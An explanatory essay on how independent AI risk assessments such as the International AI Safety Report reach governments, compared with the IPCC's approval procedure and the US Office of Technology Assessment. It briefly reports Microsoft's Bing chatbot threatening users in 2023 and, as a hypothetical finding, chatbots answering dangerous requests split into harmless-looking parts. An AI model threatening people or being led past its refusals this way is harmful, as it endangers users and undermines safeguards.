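# Getting an independent AI risk assessment used by governments and companies

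## What an AI risk assessment is and what it means for one to be used

An independent AI risk assessment is a scientific report on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well the safeguards work. Its writers do not answer to the developers, the companies that train the systems. Most focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments launched at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. These reports are not binding, so their effect depends on who reads them, when, and what those readers already want.

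An assessment contains little new research. Its writers read existing studies and judge what they show overall, to inform decision-makers. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it and bringing scientists to a consensus. There is plenty of AI research to synthesise. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but argues that nobody is yet doing the work of building consensus.

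Biological weapons show why a risk assessment needs to combine findings from different studies. One team may find that a model answers laboratory questions as well as a specialist does. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether novices can follow the answers, how hard the materials are to get, and whether the model's safeguards hold, which other teams study. Bengio and colleagues combine this evidence and conclude that AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and that it remains difficult to tell how far material barriers still hold back anyone who wants such a weapon. A minister needs both findings, and tests of a model alone could not have produced the second.

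### Who can act on a finding

Legislators can turn a finding into a duty that binds every developer, but major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Officials can act under existing laws without waiting for a parliament. They can write guidance, set the terms on which a ministry buys software, pay for a testing laboratory or ask a company for documents.

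Developers are the only readers who can change a model before the public gets it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This shows that a risk finding can change a release decision, but not whether a finding from an outside assessment can.

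### What counts as use

The terms for different kinds of use come from research on how governments use social science, much of which goes back to the American sociologist Carol Weiss. Use is instrumental when somebody changes a decision because of a finding. It is conceptual when a finding changes how officials or companies think about a problem but doesn't lead to a traceable decision. It is symbolic when somebody cites a report to justify a decision already made.

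Suppose an assessment concludes that chatbots which refuse a dangerous request will often answer it once the user splits it into ten harmless-looking ones. An official who is buying a chatbot for the civil service adds a contract clause requiring the vendor to test the system with split requests. This use is instrumental, because she would not have thought of the clause without the assessment. A member of parliament hears of the same finding at a briefing and stops asking companies whether their models refuse, asking instead who looks at whole conversations. This use is conceptual, because it leads to no bill but changes the question he asks. Other members pick up the question, and after a year nobody remembers where it came from. A minister who had already decided in the spring to open a testing centre quotes the finding in an autumn speech as the reason for the centre. This use is symbolic,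 and an opponent of the centre could use the assessment in the same way by quoting its paragraph on uncertainty.

People who write reports tend to hope for direct use, such as a clause in a contract, but Weiss thought they should expect their work to change the questions officials ask. Officials, she wrote in 1977, use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, who has spent her career between education research and policy, quotes this line with approval. Weiss's 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, explains why direct use is rare. According to AcaWiki's summary, it requires several things at once: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that fit the choice at hand. The findings must also reach those people while they are considering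 the issue, and must not conflict with strong political interests. Even when all these conditions are met, she observed, the decisions are usually minor. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, likewise criticise the habit of imagining a single decision-maker who starts with a question, looks up the research, weighs it and applies it.

In Weiss's view, conceptual use does not always do good, because wrong generalisations spread by the same route as right ones. She thought research that arrives after people have taken sides rarely changes their minds, but that a finding with ready-made supporters is more likely to affect the outcome. Her list also includes uses unrelated to a study's findings, such as deflecting criticism of a government agency or gaining prestige by allying it with well-known researchers.

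Citations and press coverage are therefore poor measures of use. Symbolic use produces many citations but changes nothing, because the decision has already been made. Conceptual use can have a large effect without being cited. Instrumental use inside a company may never become public, because developers have incentives to keep such information to themselves. Press coverage is also biased, as Weiss noted, because sensational research gets the attention while important work may go unnoticed.

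Better evidence relates more directly to the decision. It might be drafts of a rule from before and after the report, or an official's account of which option she had favoured and what made her drop it. Publication, attention and effect on a decision each need separate proof, and proof of the first two is much easier to find.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Environmental policy research offers a widely used account of why some assessments gain influence. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argued that efforts to apply science are more likely to succeed when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. Salience is how well an assessment answers the questions its readers have to decide, when they have to decide them. Credibility is whether readers believe the evidence and reasoning.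 Legitimacy is whether they think the process was fair and included the people it concerns.

A companion working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), explains that all of these qualities are judgements by particular readers, so one report can be credible to a science ministry and suspect to a farmers' union. Few readers can check the science themselves, so they judge by who took part, which institutions backed the work, and whether "interests" seem to have settled the result. The paper's most important claim is that an assessment that falls too low on any one quality will probably fail, however strong it is on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientific standing, but it addressed questions that held little interest for the governments in the biodiversity treaty, which largely ignored it. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science,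 had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists were involved.

The evidence for the theory consists of case comparisons. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers told scientists what they needed to know about a shrinking aquifer. Federal and university researchers built the models, and local intermediaries translated between the groups. Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to restrict pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents.

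This is suggestive evidence for the theory, but a researcher who judges legitimacy after the fact will be tempted to find it wherever people used the information. AI also differs in that some readers of a risk assessment would rather not have an answer, while farmers above a falling water table wanted one.

Strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another, most visibly when assessors involve governments. Ministries that nominate experts and comment on drafts have less ground to call the result unfair, and they can tell the writers what decisions they are about to make. But their involvement adds rounds of review, and a delay of a few months matters in AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour in the year or so between the first and second editions of the International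 AI Safety Report. Government involvement may also make readers suspect that politics shaped the findings. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI and named politicisation as one of its key challenges.

Keeping governments out also does harm, because isolated writers lose sight of the choices their readers face. Scientific quality and fairness don't always conflict. Adding an expert from a country that the panel had left out may improve both. Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing such aims, but they did find that people who consciously work at it do better than people who ignore the problem.

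### The policy window and the evidence dilemma

Salience depends heavily on timing. The political scientist John Kingdon described a policy window, a short period when change is possible because a problem, a workable proposal and political will, which develop separately, coincide. An accident can draw wide attention to a problem when no ministry has a proposal ready, and a sound proposal can go unused for years because nobody in power wants it. A crisis or a change of government may bring all three together until attention moves on. Cash and colleagues cite Kingdon when they argue that information can fail simply because it arrives too early or too late.

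Assessors cannot choose when an opportunity to influence policy will arise, but they can have the relevant chapter ready. Even then, the chapter may become outdated while a law based on it is still in force. Some rules impose duties on developers when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such thresholds.

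The larger difficulty is that in AI the opportunity to act may come before the evidence does. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions" that may become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition of their report described the risk of acting early more mildly: measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reproduces that passage.

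Other documents have adopted the phrase, which makes it a decent example of conceptual use. The California report treats the dilemma as part of its foundations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the phrase as a section heading and to frame a choice between risks to work on now and risks to defer until more evidence exists. It also says that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm could be severe. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether its researchers would have sorted the risks differently without the phrase.

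*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, because waiting is not a way to get it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study. A good record can mislead too, because the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

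If they are right, the dilemma is much weaker for some measures than for others. A duty to document tests is a burden, but a far smaller one than a ban if the risk proves imaginary, and it gets everybody evidence sooner. The dilemma remains as strong as ever for measures that are hard to reverse. Their opponents are concerned about such measures too. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose article Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal". The two camps are closer on light rules for gathering evidence than their rhetoric suggests.

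### Why assessors decline to recommend

The International AI Safety Report is policy-neutral, meaning that it sets out evidence that bears on policy but recommends no policy. One reason is that this allows people who disagree strongly about what to do to write one account of the evidence. The writing group of the 2026 edition includes Casper and Bommasani, and also Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan has called it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). Neutrality also allows governments with incompatible laws to nominate advisers without committing themselves to anything. It protects the report's credibility, since a reader who dislikes a recommendation has a motive to doubt the evidence behind it. And how much risk a society should accept is a question of values, on which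 scientists have no special authority.

The main objection is that neutrality lets readers do nothing. A government that turns down a recommendation leaves a refusal on the record, but it can publicly endorse a neutral report without agreeing with each finding or refusing anything. This is worrying because, as Casper and colleagues describe, calls for more evidence have been used to oppose regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and industries later used the same appeal against rules on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues criticize the demand for more evidence, not neutral assessments. But a careful assessment has to list what remains unknown, and anyone who wants to delay action can quote that list.

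Defenders of neutrality fairly point out that readers can ignore recommendations too, and that an assessment can be blunt about consequences without recommending anything, for instance by stating which attacks a safeguard fails to stop. This helps an official who wants to act but doesn't know how, though it does little to persuade a reader who is looking for a reason to wait.

### Capture and consultation

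Capture occurs when an interested party gains enough influence over an assessment, or over its use, to turn it to that party's advantage. The party may be a developer or, equally, a government that wants its own programme confirmed.

An assessment can have contact with companies and governments without being captured by them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as did about thirty civil society organisations. Part of the report's secretariat sits in the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models. But the writers had full discretion over the content and took up comments where they thought it appropriate. This is ordinary consultation, in which outsiders comment, people with opposed interests get the same chance, and the writers make the final decisions. It would start to become capture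 if a company could veto a passage, choose the authors or see drafts that its critics could not.

Companies can still influence a formally independent assessment. Assessors rely on other people's studies, and companies publish many of them. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. A company can also influence how an assessment is used, by quoting its uncertainties to legislators and leaving out its findings.

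Capture is hard to prove from the text alone, because a company's engineers know their systems and the writers may have changed a passage because the engineers were right, as they sometimes are. To tell whether the writers were persuaded or pressured, an outsider would need to see the company's comments, the evidence that came with them and the writers' replies, including those refusing a request.

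## Two older bodies that assessed science for governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes much of what an outsider would need to judge who influenced an assessment. Once a report is final, the panel posts the review drafts, the comments from governments and experts, and the authors' replies. It also gives governments an unusually large role in the writing. Officials from its 195 member states go through the summary of each report line by line with the scientists. Governments have maintained the panel since 1988. Bommasani is among those who want AI science to borrow from its procedure.

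Congress created the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. OTA's staff wrote for Congress, but the legislators who oversaw the office did not negotiate the wording of its reports.

### How governments approve an IPCC report

Under the IPCC's procedural rules (2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Some governments use this stage to keep subjects out of the report. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes oil-producing countries objecting to terms such as "fossil fuel" because they wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming.

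Next, governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The elected officers of the relevant working group choose authors from the nominees and may add others. The authors assess the published research and write a first draft, which other experts review, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments.

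At the end, governments "accept" the long chapters, which means that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). They "approve" the short summary for policymakers, which means that they agree on every line.

An approval session usually takes a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors, who sit on a podium. A sentence is settled when nobody asks to speak. When a delegate asks for a change, the authors judge whether the chapters support it and may offer other wording. If the disagreement persists, the chair can send the countries concerned to a smaller meeting, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any compromise goes back to the full session. If there is no compromise, the governments can record the dissent in a footnote or in the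 minutes, or agree to drop the passage.

The rules give the scientists no written veto over the summary. They require it to match the chapters and say that the lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that it does. The scientists' power comes from practice. De Pryck and Hulme explain that governments would face severe criticism if they changed a statement without the authors' consent. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. Such threats work only occasionally. Scientists can usually block a false sentence, but they have more trouble saving a true one because a few governments can withhold the consensus it needs.

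In return, governments find the text hard to disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chairman, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the governments there had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck and Hulme report a general expectation that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the climate talks. Negotiators can then discuss what to do without first arguing about how much the planet has warmed.

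The procedure is slow. The panel published its first assessment in 1990 and completed its sixth in 2023. Little of that time goes to line-by-line approval, which takes a week, or to the two main rounds of review, which need only about four months in total. The scale of the work probably matters more. The sixth assessment had 782 authors and drew almost 200,000 review comments. A smaller assessment could go through government approval in less than six years.

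### A section that lost two-thirds of its words

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the working group on limiting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had major responsibility for its section on international cooperation. The research behind that section was awkward for the delegates, whose governments had been negotiating binding targets for almost twenty years. Economists had predicted in the early 1990s that sovereign states would struggle to agree on such targets, and most later studies supported that prediction. Tol (2022) explains in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* that when one country cuts its emissions, every country benefits, even those that cut nothing. Each therefore has a reason to leave the cuts to others, and no world government can make them share the burden.

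The section shrank from 677 words in the draft to 233 in the approved version, according to *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). At the same session, governments also removed three figures that sorted countries' emissions by region or income, a sensitive subject when countries were arguing over who should cut emissions most.

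Stavins protested to the working group's co-chairs and published his letter. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he objected that many of the delegates were negotiators in the talks that his section assessed, and that one or two countries could get a sentence removed. He later stressed in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had found passages inconsistent with their negotiating positions but had not questioned the science. He agreed to the result because he saw no alternative. "If I had not agreed, it would have brought down the house of cards," he said in an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

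Carbon Brief pointed out that the deleted material stayed in the full report, and the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer maintained that the approved summary remained scientifically credible. Neither point answers Stavins, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still no longer explain why the talks kept failing, and far fewer people read the full report.

Other authors disagreed about the lessons of Berlin. David Victor told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies which need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and he saw no way to fix that. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues defended government approval in SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that approval is what sets IPCC reports apart from many other technical reports, and that shielding the scientists from governments would probably make the summary less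 relevant to policy.

### Whether Berlin was typical

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and approved texts of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 percent. Even politically sensitive passages tended to get longer, and the large cuts came where governments failed to reach consensus.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the approved text |
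|---|---|---|
| The apparent pause in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions over time (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation (2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (2014 synthesis) | 156 | 0 |

They also classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary's authors had made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session more often addressed policy relevance or added examples. Most government involvement therefore looks like ordinary consultation.

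The study should be read with some caution because Christopher Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, and the team relied on its own knowledge of the revisions to classify them. Word counts also don't show whether added text explains a finding more fully or only qualifies it. Field said that some statements came out "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". The study is still strong evidence against the idea that governments routinely strip the substance from these summaries. Its results fit better with a procedure that works for most findings but fails on the few that threaten a government's negotiating position.

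Commercial interests can add to the pressure. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes a later session in Switzerland where several countries lobbied to weaken or remove references to the environmental harm from burning fossil fuels and eating meat. According to the news reports it draws on, delegates from countries that produce these goods often succeeded.

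Tol's broader criticism is that governments can accept being told that their plans are too weak, because plans change, but are much less willing to sign a statement that a policy they have already carried out failed. Every minister can blame another country if global emissions keep rising, but it is clear who sponsored a wasteful subsidy. One study he cites found that 70 percent of households that bought a subsidised electric car would have bought one without the subsidy. Tol says that the IPCC made little use of such work when it estimated the costs of cutting emissions, and he expects the problem to grow as more policies have results to evaluate.

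The Berlin deletions make part of this argument persuasive, but other parts fit the evidence less well. Several of the omissions Tol complains of are in the chapters, which governments don't negotiate line by line, so the authors' own habits may explain them. The sixth assessment did discuss evidence on existing policies, and concluded that most carbon-pricing schemes studied had reduced emissions. Tol also has a personal stake, because some of the neglected papers are his, and he remarks that the IPCC has a long history of ignoring him.

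He would remedy this by moving control of the panel from foreign and environment ministries to research ministries, funding agencies or national academies. He accepts that political support was crucial in the early years, but believes the panel has since won it.

### From an approved text to a decision

Events in 2018 suggest that governments can still withdraw that support. They had invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and they approved the report's summary by consensus in October 2018. The United States then had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused because they worried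 that others would use it to call for more stringent action. The conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

Approval had some effect, since the four governments argued over a verb and did not try to rewrite the findings. But approval did not oblige anyone to act on the findings, and a change of administration was enough for the United States to distance itself from a process it had helped to create.

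An earlier number, from the IPCC's 2007 report on limiting emissions, had more influence. A box on page 776 gave a range of cuts for industrialised countries, 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, consistent with a low level of warming. That December, negotiators in Bali argued over whether to put the range in their agreement, and settled on a footnote that cited the page. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent, a figure Lahn and Sundqvist trace back to the box. This is an unusually clear case of instrumental use, because the finding became the content of a binding order. The figure was usable without line-by-line approval, since the box was in a chapter, which governments had accepted without negotiating its wording. It helped that the box gave a number, a date and a group of countries.

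The IPCC has also changed how people understand the problem. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) traces the idea of a carbon budget, a fixed limit on the total carbon dioxide humanity can emit while keeping warming below a given level. Earlier reports had focused on stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases at an acceptable level. From 2013 the panel emphasised total emissions, which implies that emissions must eventually stop. The idea sharpened disputes over how to divide the remaining budget and supported calls for "net zero" emissions. Governments still approved the finding, and the passage on total emissions almost doubled in length during the approval process. This suggests that a finding with uncomfortable consequences can survive approval, perhaps more easily when it doesn't specify which countries must bear them.

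Government ownership of the IPCC's findings does not extend to all legislators. In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 British members of parliament by what year global emissions had to peak to keep warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC's answer, 2025, had been in the headlines the year before. Just under 15 percent chose it, about the share expected from random guessing among the six dates offered. The figure was 27 percent for Labour members and 8.5 percent for Conservatives. The British government had approved the IPCC's summary, but that evidently did little to inform parliament, although the survey left out ministers and tested only one finding.

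### An office inside the legislature

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to inform legislators directly. In the preceding years, members of Congress had fought the Nixon administration over a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system, and most of the government's experts worked for the president. OTA answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The board appointed the director, decided which studies to start and voted on whether to release finished reports.

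A committee chair could request a study independently, or on behalf of the senior member from the other party or a majority of the committee. A small team then recruited an advisory panel of academics, companies and campaign groups with different interests in the question. The panel criticised the drafts but didn't have to agree with the result, and OTA alone took responsibility for it. Most reports set out several policy options with their likely consequences and recommended none of them, so OTA was policy-neutral in much the same way as the IPCC.

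The office produced about 750 studies. In one, from 1983, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Supporters of OTA often cite this as a success, but trade unions had been campaigning against the tests for years, so it is hard to say how much the study contributed to the ban.

Critics mainly complained that OTA was slow. A major study could take a year and a half or more, while a Congress lasts two years, so a committee might vote before its answer arrived. Some Republicans also thought the office leaned left. Its first chairman was the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy, and in 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve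 as a basis for policy. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it. That conclusion probably would not have survived if the Pentagon had had to approve every line.

### Why Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections the Republicans won both chambers for the first time in forty years. They had promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself, and they cut the staff of House committees by a third. The proposed budget for 1996 left out OTA. Amo Houghton, a Republican who sat on its board, persuaded the House to keep some money for its work, but the Senate voted against saving it and the final bill adopted the Senate's position. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, though Congress never repealed the law that had created it.

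Slowness alone does not explain why members of Congress voted against OTA in 1995 rather than earlier. The office had worked at much the same pace for two decades, and committees run by both parties had kept sending it requests. The complaint did give members a respectable reason for their vote.

Bias explains the timing of OTA's closure only a little better. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, at the height of the quarrel over missile defence, and OTA kept its funding. If its reports had been badly slanted, the Republicans who knew it best should have been the most eager to close it, but one of them led the effort to save it. Resentment over missile defence probably lost it some votes.

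The wish to save money explains when Congress closed OTA, but the agency cost only about $22 million a year, roughly one percent of the budget for Congress and its agencies. The closure was also symbolic, because it let the new majority say it had abolished a whole agency of its own. Neither motive explains why Congress closed OTA but kept the Congressional Research Service, which also supplies it with analysis.

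The most convincing explanation is that the two bodies served different people. The research service answers questions from any member's office, often within days, so every member had a reason to keep it. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and the elections had just replaced all of them. Dozens of new representatives had never used it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had become neutral to survive, because taking sides would have made enemies among the many committees it depended on. Neutrality protected OTA from attack by one faction but also meant that no faction needed it enough to fight for it.

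Later events support this reading. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and did not bring the office back, though they could have done so by funding it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out. The same year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead.

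The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, began writing technology assessments with a trial in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Members of both parties rely on the office's audits, so the team has a better chance of surviving a hostile majority in Congress than OTA had as a separate agency. But the team answers to the head of the office and has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its studies.

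## How the International AI Safety Report reaches governments

Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International AI Safety Report has governments nominate experts to comment on drafts, but it doesn't require governments to approve the text. Bengio, its chair, named the IPCC as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. He can settle the wording himself, which no IPCC official can do. This lets the report come out quickly and stops any one country from deleting a paragraph it finds awkward. But because no government has agreed to any particular sentence, a minister can ignore a finding without going back on anything her country signed.

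### Who settles the text

Thirty nations agreed to the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the scope, choice of writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The reports must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

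An advisory panel of government nominees comments on the drafts and meets at least twice for each report. The UN and the EU also have seats, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined later.

Suppose a government's nominee to the panel thinks a draft overstates how much AI helps hackers. She tells the panel, and the secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If another nominee wants the passage made stronger, the chair and the secretariat look for wording both can accept. If they find none, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and the first nominee can have her view printed in a footnote or an appendix. At the IPCC, her government could have held up the sentence until the authors offered different wording.

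The secretariat, which began as a team of British officials in AISI, brings the panel together and advises the chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the text suitable for officials. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home" for it.

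Governments have nominated people with very different jobs. The July 2025 membership list, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, includes professors, chief scientific advisers, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and Japan's nominee, the chief technology officer of Sony. Australia and the Philippines had not yet filled their seats.

Panel members' second task is to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is the most direct way for the report to reach a ministry, and how well it works probably depends on the member's job. The EU's nominee, an adviser in the European AI Office, can raise a finding with colleagues who supervise developers, while a professor first has to find an official who will listen. Members may also be asked to promote a report they argued against.

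### An objection to the tone

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, was deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder. In April 2024 he told the Business Post that the coming report would give policymakers broad guidance on regulation (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*). The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May. Its appendix of differing views includes Seoighe's concern that the general tone was "excessively negative".

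Seoighe accepted that the text described the future as open, but he worried that its language would still leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He was objecting more to the report's usefulness than to its accuracy. A worried official might act sooner or might decide that nothing will help, and the note gives no evidence about which is more common. The executive summary also states more than once that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Even so, the report left a bleak impression on Seoighe, who was the kind of reader it was meant for.

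Seoighe's second complaint was easier to act on. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission and asked for more on education, democratic processes and the range of possible regulation. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he said that "the team in the UK" had dealt with the human rights objection in later drafts. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist in Dublin, joined the project, and Seoighe described himself as a conduit between the report and Ireland's experts.

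So a nominee without a veto changed the report, though the change was not guaranteed to last. The 2026 edition focuses on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves human rights, fairness and privacy largely to other assessments, such as the new UN panel's.

Seoighe, one of 32 panel members, wrote the only two dissenting notes in the interim report. The other members may have agreed with the text, or may have seen little point in printing an objection that would change nothing.

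Companies had less access than governments at first. Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives for the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, although Sony's technology chief already sat on the panel as Japan's nominee. References from AI companies carried an asterisk. Bengio then invited evidence from companies for the full report, reasoning that they drive the technology and do much of the research on its risks. When that report came out, the UK government claimed "no industry or government influence over the content" but also thanked industry leaders for valuable input. Seoighe's account shows that a government nominee's comments changed the text, so both statements can be true only if "influence" means control.

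### Timed for summits

The organisers have timed each main edition for an international AI summit, when ministers and their advisers have to speak about AI anyway.

| Date | Publication | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| October 2025 | First key update, on capabilities and what they imply for risks | Between summits |
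| November 2025 | Second key update, on safeguards and risk management | Between summits |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Delhi summit, February 2026 |

Summits give assessors a deadline and an audience. The deadline seems to have worked, since 75 experts produced the interim report in about six months. But the host country sets the agenda, which may have changed by the time a report arrives, and a report published days before a summit reaches delegations whose positions are probably settled. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, came out at the end of January for a meeting in February. It was due in the last quarter of 2024 under the 2024 rules, which would have given officials at least another month with it.

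The key updates addressed a different timing problem. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained that no single annual report could keep up. When the first edition came out, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were new and their implications were uncertain. By October 2025, developers were training all the major general-purpose models to reason this way.

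On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5 percent at the start of the year to about 25 percent. One study estimated that the best systems had a 50 percent success rate on software and research tasks about 40 minutes long in January and over two hours long in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards against weapons misuse. An official relying on the January report would have missed these changes. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the update as a bridge to the next full report.

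The second update followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in 2025, but it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

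Each update covers a different subject, so someone drafting rules on company risk management could read the second and skip the first. Ministries may not have noticed either one, since neither came with a summit to draw attention to it.

The same difficulty arose again in 2026. In September, Daystar University in Kenya hosted a launch of the edition published that February. That edition was already seven months old, and the first edition was judged to need an update after about nine months.

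### What an official gets to read

The 2026 edition runs to 220 pages, so most officials will read something shorter. Bengio and colleagues open with a brief list of what has changed since the previous edition, followed by an executive summary. Many of the summary's headings are findings, such as "Capabilities are improving rapidly but unevenly", so a reader who only skims them still learns something. Unlike the IPCC's summary for policymakers, this summary did not need any government's approval.

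The UK government published translations of the first edition's executive summary in the official UN languages other than English, which are Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The second edition added forecasts and scenarios, drawing on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, because Bengio wanted to show policymakers a range of outcomes in more specific terms.

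Any shorter version of the report has to leave things out. The 2026 report says that AI agents can *reliably* complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead mentions tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The figures are compatible, because a system that completes a two-hour task half the time will be reliable only on much shorter ones. But a minister whose staff read the press release would get a more dramatic picture than one whose staff read the report.

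National versions add their own emphasis. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* web page names the country's panel member and the Australian groups that contributed, and repeats that the report recommends no policies. It then concludes that, since AI progress might stall, continue or speed up, developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management practices. Governments are supposed to draw their own conclusions from a neutral report, but this conclusion is so general that no Australian official has to do anything differently because of it.

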